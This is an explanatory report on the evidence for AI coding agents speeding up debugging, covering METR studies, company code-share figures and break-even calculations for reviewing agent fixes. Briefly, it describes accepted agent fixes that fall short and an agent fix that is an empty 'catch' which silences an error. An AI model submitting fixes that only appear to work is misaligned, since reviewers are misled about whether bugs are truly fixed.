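Surveys are much easier to run than trials, and they produce much larger estimates of the speedup from AI. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

The respondents also estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in the first trial were losing time with it. The survey and the trial covered different people and measured different things, so both results could be right. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew that developers in the earlier trial had felt faster than they were.

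AI may well have sped up many of these respondents a great deal. But a survey answer can't show by how much, because even developers who timed their own work task by task in 2025 were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

### Can the coding results stand in for debugging?

For software work in general, the evidence now leans towards a productivity gain. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models bring "material acceleration" and that the true effect is probably larger than the effect in the raw data. But *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming studies, describes the evidence on productivity as mixed.

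A gain on a mixture of tasks could come entirely from writing new features and tests, with no gain on bugs. A few long episodes take up most debugging time, but the developers in METR's first trial broke large tasks into pieces of about two hours at most. If agents mainly speed up quick fixes, the average task could get faster while the worst bugs take as long as before. Agents could also help with the long bugs, and finding the cause of one two-day bug would save more time than speeding up dozens of quick fixes.

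Only a trial on bugs can settle this, and METR's plans include designs that might work. One is to randomly assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. Another is to give everyone the same tasks, which suits debugging well. Researchers could use real bugs whose causes they already know, and stop timing only when a fix passes hidden checks.

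The disadvantage of a trial with set bugs is that the participants wouldn't know the code. The maintainers in METR's first trial knew their projects extremely well, which seems to be one reason AI slowed them down. Testing newcomers would probably overstate how much AI helps the people who do most of a project's debugging.

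## What do these results mean for claims about productivity?

Companies that build coding agents often describe their progress by the share of code that AI writes, which doesn't measure how much time anyone saves. Two calculations relate the evidence on bug fixes to time saved. One shows how long people can spend reviewing each fix before using the agent takes more time than it saves, and the other shows the effect of faster debugging on a developer's work overall. Together they suggest that agents can save time on debugging where review is quick, but that faster debugging alone can't produce the productivity multiples that some companies report.

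### The share of code that AI writes

AI generates 75% of new code at Google, and developers then review it. The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*.

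These shares depend on what a company counts. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic's leaders put the figure above 90% by including scripts and experimental code. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had predicted a 90% share and seemingly called the prediction "absolutely true". In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research judged the prediction probably false in the straightforward sense and questioned whether a speed-up for engineers can be inferred from the share of code AI writes.

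Company targets can also raise the share of AI-assisted code. Meta wanted 55% of code changes in certain groups to be agent-assisted by the end of 2025, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. If a company tells its engineers to use agents, that share will rise whether or not they finish their work sooner.

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it surveyed 130 of its research staff, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR's first trial is a good reason to agree, because developers in it felt faster while working more slowly.

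AI writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but with little measured speed-up. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the report's figures show that AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

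Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, suggested the opposite in an interview published on 29 November, calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The lab had released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks to 18 November. However, its parent company, Alphabet, also planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which could explain some of that pace. The lab may have made progress since the report, so both statements could be right. For now the October finding carries more weight, because it comes from a formal assessment, while the November remark was an executive's judgement.

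### Hours saved and company output

Vendors more often quote time savings. GitHub's best-known claim is that developers finish 55% faster with its Copilot assistant. It comes from a 2022 study of one task, writing a small web server in JavaScript. Dubach points out in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* that only 35 people completed the task, that the confidence interval ran from 21% to 89%, and that GitHub did not assess the quality of the code.

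According to *AI in engineering*, a 2026 summary from DX, a company that sells productivity measurement, developers say they are saving more time with AI every quarter. DX adds that these gains are not leading evenly to better outcomes, and raises concerns about pull request size and failure rates. Self-reported hours could also contain the error that METR found.

Dubach summarises a June 2025 study of more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams by Faros AI, which analyses companies' engineering data. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, and the average request was 154% larger. If size means lines changed, these teams merged about five times as much code (1.98 × 2.54) to finish a fifth more tasks. Review time rose by 91% and bugs by 9%, while company-wide measures of delivery stayed flat. Teams that adopt AI heavily may differ from others in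 other ways, so AI may not have caused all of these changes.

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, found different results on speed in 2024 and 2025. In 2024, each increase of 25 percentage points in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower delivery throughput and 7.2% lower stability. In 2025, adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with greater instability. METR's results also changed, from a slowdown in its first trial to a likely speed-up in its second (METR, 2026), so the older, pessimistic figures on speed are probably out of date. None of these studies reports debugging separately.

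### When does a fix repay its review?

The time that a reviewed fix saves, on average, is:

```
net time = p × s − r
```

Here *p* is the share of fixes that people accept, *s* is the human time that an accepted fix saves, including the review that a hand-written fix would have needed, and *r* is the average time people spend reviewing a fix, accepted or not. The maintainer in the first example of review costs spends 20 minutes on each of ten fixes and accepts one, which saves an hour. The net saving per fix is 0.1 × 60 − 20 = −14 minutes, a loss of 140 minutes over the ten fixes.

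The fixes save as much time as their review takes when *r/s* equals *p*. If a team accepts a quarter of the fixes, it can therefore spend up to a quarter of the time saved by an accepted fix on reviewing each one without losing time overall.

Some accepted fixes need repairing later. If *f* is the extra chance of a repair compared with human code, and *c* is the time it takes, the calculation becomes:

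```
net time = p × (s − f × c) − r
```

The counts that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used for the odds ratio of 1.62 give an *f* of about 0.013 (3.68% minus 2.34%). They cover merged changes of all kinds, so this *f* is only a proxy for bug fixes. The table shows how long the average review can take before it cancels out the time saved, assuming an accepted fix saves an hour.

| Fixes | Acceptance rate (*p*) | No later repairs | Each repair takes 1 hour | Each repair takes 10 hours |
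|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Engineering Agent, published | 0.255 | 15 min | 15 min | 13 min |
| Google's FlowAgent, previewed | 0.44 | 26 min | 26 min | 23 min |
| Open-source bug fixes, submitted | 0.65 | 39 min | 38 min | 34 min |

Later repairs make little difference unless each takes far longer than fixing the original bug, as repairing a silent failure might. Accepted fixes that never worked could matter more. In Qi and colleagues' test, 12 of 30 merged performance fixes fell short. If the same share (40%) of accepted open-source fixes saved no time, the break-even review time would fall from 39 minutes to 23. This calculation only shows how sensitive the result is to failed fixes.

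None of the three acceptance rates fits the formula exactly. Meta's engineers never reviewed about a fifth of the published fixes, and counting only the reviewed ones raises *p* to 0.315 and the break-even time to 19 minutes. FlowAgent's 0.44 leaves out the notices that developers never opened, about eight for every fix they applied. If developers spent half a minute glancing at each one, that would add four minutes per applied fix. The open-source rate favors the agents most, because it leaves out the time developers spent requesting the fixes they merged and on any attempts they discarded.

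Good values for *s* and *r* are scarcer. Google's developers took a median of 27 minutes to produce a new version after a test failure. If an applied FlowAgent fix saved all of that time, developers would break even by spending 12 minutes on each preview, and reading a small fix to a test should usually take less. FlowAgent therefore probably saves time on the fixes that people open. Breaking even is harder with security bugs. At Meta's acceptance rate, the ImageMagick maintainer who needed 30 to 60 minutes to read a report would break even only if each accepted fix saved two to four hours.

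### How much can faster debugging add to the whole job?

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the gain for a whole job when only part of it speeds up. If debugging takes a share *d* of the work and becomes *k* times faster:

```
overall gain = 1 / (1 − d + d/k)
```

With *d* = 0.35 and *k* = 2, the gain is 1.21, so 100 hours of work would take 82.5. If debugging took no time, the other 65 hours would remain, so the gain could not exceed 1.54.

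The 0.35 is an assumption, because there seems to be no reliable measurement of *d*. The nearest figure that Dubach reports is an estimate by Bain, a consultancy, that writing and testing code takes 25% to 35% of software development. Dubach counts debugging among the remaining work, alongside review, meetings and documentation. A range of values is therefore safer:

| Share of work spent debugging (*d*) | Debugging twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
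|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 0.20 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 0.35 | 1.21 | 1.46 | 1.54 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |

Even *k* = 2 is hard for an agent to reach. By Li and Coblenz's timings, an agent that wrote the fix instantly but did nothing else would make debugging 1.15 times faster and, at *d* = 0.35, the whole job 1.05 times faster. To reach *k* = 2, it would also have to reduce the 57% of debugging time spent understanding the bug. If it reproduced the bug and wrote the fix instantly, and halved the time spent on understanding, *k* would be slightly above 2.

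Faster debugging alone could produce a fourfold productivity gain, like the median estimate at Anthropic, only if debugging took up at least three-quarters of the work. Anthropic's staff use Claude for much more than debugging, so their estimate is possible, but it isn't evidence about bug fixes.

### Review capacity as a limit

Once reviewers have no time left, writing fixes faster doesn't get more of them merged. A team with ten hours a week for review, at 20 minutes a fix, can review 30 fixes a week. It would merge about 8 of them at Meta's acceptance rate and about 20 at the open-source rate, whether its agents wrote 30 fixes or 300.

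The same reasoning shows when to filter fixes before people see them. In Cambronero and colleagues' test at Google, the strictest filter cut the patches sent to reviewers from 174 to 12 and the bugs fixed from about 20 to about 6. If each good patch saves an hour, sending reviewers every patch saves the most time only when a review takes less than about four minutes. When a review takes more than roughly 15 minutes, the strictest filter saves the most time.

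Reviewers were already short of time before agents arrived. In *Learning From Developers*, Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied the mailing list where Linux developers discuss changes to memory management. In a random sample of 20 replies a year from 2015 to 2025, 92.7% came from people's own analysis and 7.3% from automatic tools. About a third of all replies were sign-offs, messages copying somebody in or other mail that reviewed nothing, but people still wrote about 89% of the rest. Design was the main subject of 40% of all replies, far ahead of style and security, and reviewing it often requires specific knowledge of that part of the kernel.

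In each year, more than half of the sampled patches received no reply, long before agents could have caused the shortage. The sample covers one part of one project, and a reply to one patch may deal with related ones, so it doesn't show that half of all kernel code is merged unread. Lin and colleagues built FLINT, a tool that uses a language model to check new patches against rules drawn from past reviews. It would save reviewers some work, but they would also have to rule out its false alarms, which made up about 35% of its reports.

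Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, and The Decoder reports that this has already happened at Anthropic. Michael Truell, who runs Cursor, has said that most teams still review code much as they did three years earlier. Cursor later bought Graphite, a code review start-up.

Experienced developers don't seem willing to skip checking agents' work. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers work with agents and surveyed another 99. The survey respondents reported changing the agent's code about half the time, even though the researchers had recruited them through AI projects on GitHub and most liked using agents. Nine of the 13 carefully reviewed every change. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, paid more attention to what the program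 did than to its code. That takes less time but would miss an ignored error that didn't occur during the session.

### What the calculations leave out

The first calculation counts every accepted fix as time saved, but agents also fix bugs that nobody would have touched. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that made one class of API errors (failed requests between programs) a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, or about ten hours a fix. Nobody was going to spend those four years, so the company's benefit was fewer errors rather than time saved, and people still spent time directing and reviewing Claude.

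Fixing an ignored error early can also prevent harm that *s* doesn't include. Suppose staff would spend ten hours on complaints and lost parcels before anyone traced them to the missing check in the shop's app. With an acceptance rate of 0.255, an hour saved per accepted fix and a 20-minute review, the shop loses about five minutes per proposed fix. If the ten hours are included, it gains almost two and a half hours. But if the accepted fix is an empty `catch`, the complaints continue and are harder to trace. And many bugs would never have hurt anyone, as Stenberg found with most of the flaws the scanner reported in curl.

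Running agents in parallel increases the number of bugs a developer can fix in a day. If an agent works for 30 minutes on each bug and the developer then spends 10 minutes checking the result, one developer can keep four agents busy. That comes to six checked fixes an hour, compared with one and a half with a single agent, before allowing for time lost in switching between them. At that point the developer is reviewing full time, so a fifth agent would only lengthen the queue.

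Finally, AI agents can save one person time while making more work for others. Someone can send a project 50 weak reports with little effort, but its maintainers have to read them all. In the pilot that Wolf and Cochran describe, the sender checked the reports first. The two days of checking per project come to roughly an hour for each of the 99 reports, or about an hour and three-quarters of expert time for each of the 55 bugs that maintainers had fixed by mid-November, not counting the maintainers' own work.

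### The optimistic and the sceptical reading

The optimistic reading is that acceptance rates are rising and reviews are getting shorter, so older measurements understate what agents can do. Anthropic reports that its staff correct or take over from Claude less often than a year ago, and that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. AI can also do some of the checking. In a retrospective test, Anthropic's automatic reviewer spotted roughly one in three of the bugs that had led to earlier claude.ai incidents.

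One of Anthropic's examples is an obscure, slow-to-fix bug, the kind that takes up most debugging time. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crash to a single debugging flag and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours. Anthropic says such work would normally take two to three days. If that speedup were typical, *k* would be about 10 for this kind of bug.

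Sceptics can point out that Anthropic sells Claude, chose the example and used a Claude model to judge whether sessions succeeded. Its engineers also know their own systems and can direct an agent well, so other teams may gain less. Faros found much more code but flat delivery, and in a field experiment with 4,867 developers that Dubach cites, those with above-median tenure had no significant gain from AI tools. More code can also mean more bugs, but if debugging became twice as fast, the 9% rise in bugs that Faros found would reduce the overall speedup only from 1.21 to 1.19 times. The extra review work is a more serious objection because it can use up the time that agents save elsewhere.

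The optimists have the better case on individual bugs, especially those with a failure that an agent can reproduce, but the sceptics have the better case on company output, where large gains in code have not produced comparable gains in finished work. Google could measure *r* for its own repairs by timing how long developers spend on each FlowAgent preview. Measuring *s* would still require a comparison group of developers who debug without the agent.
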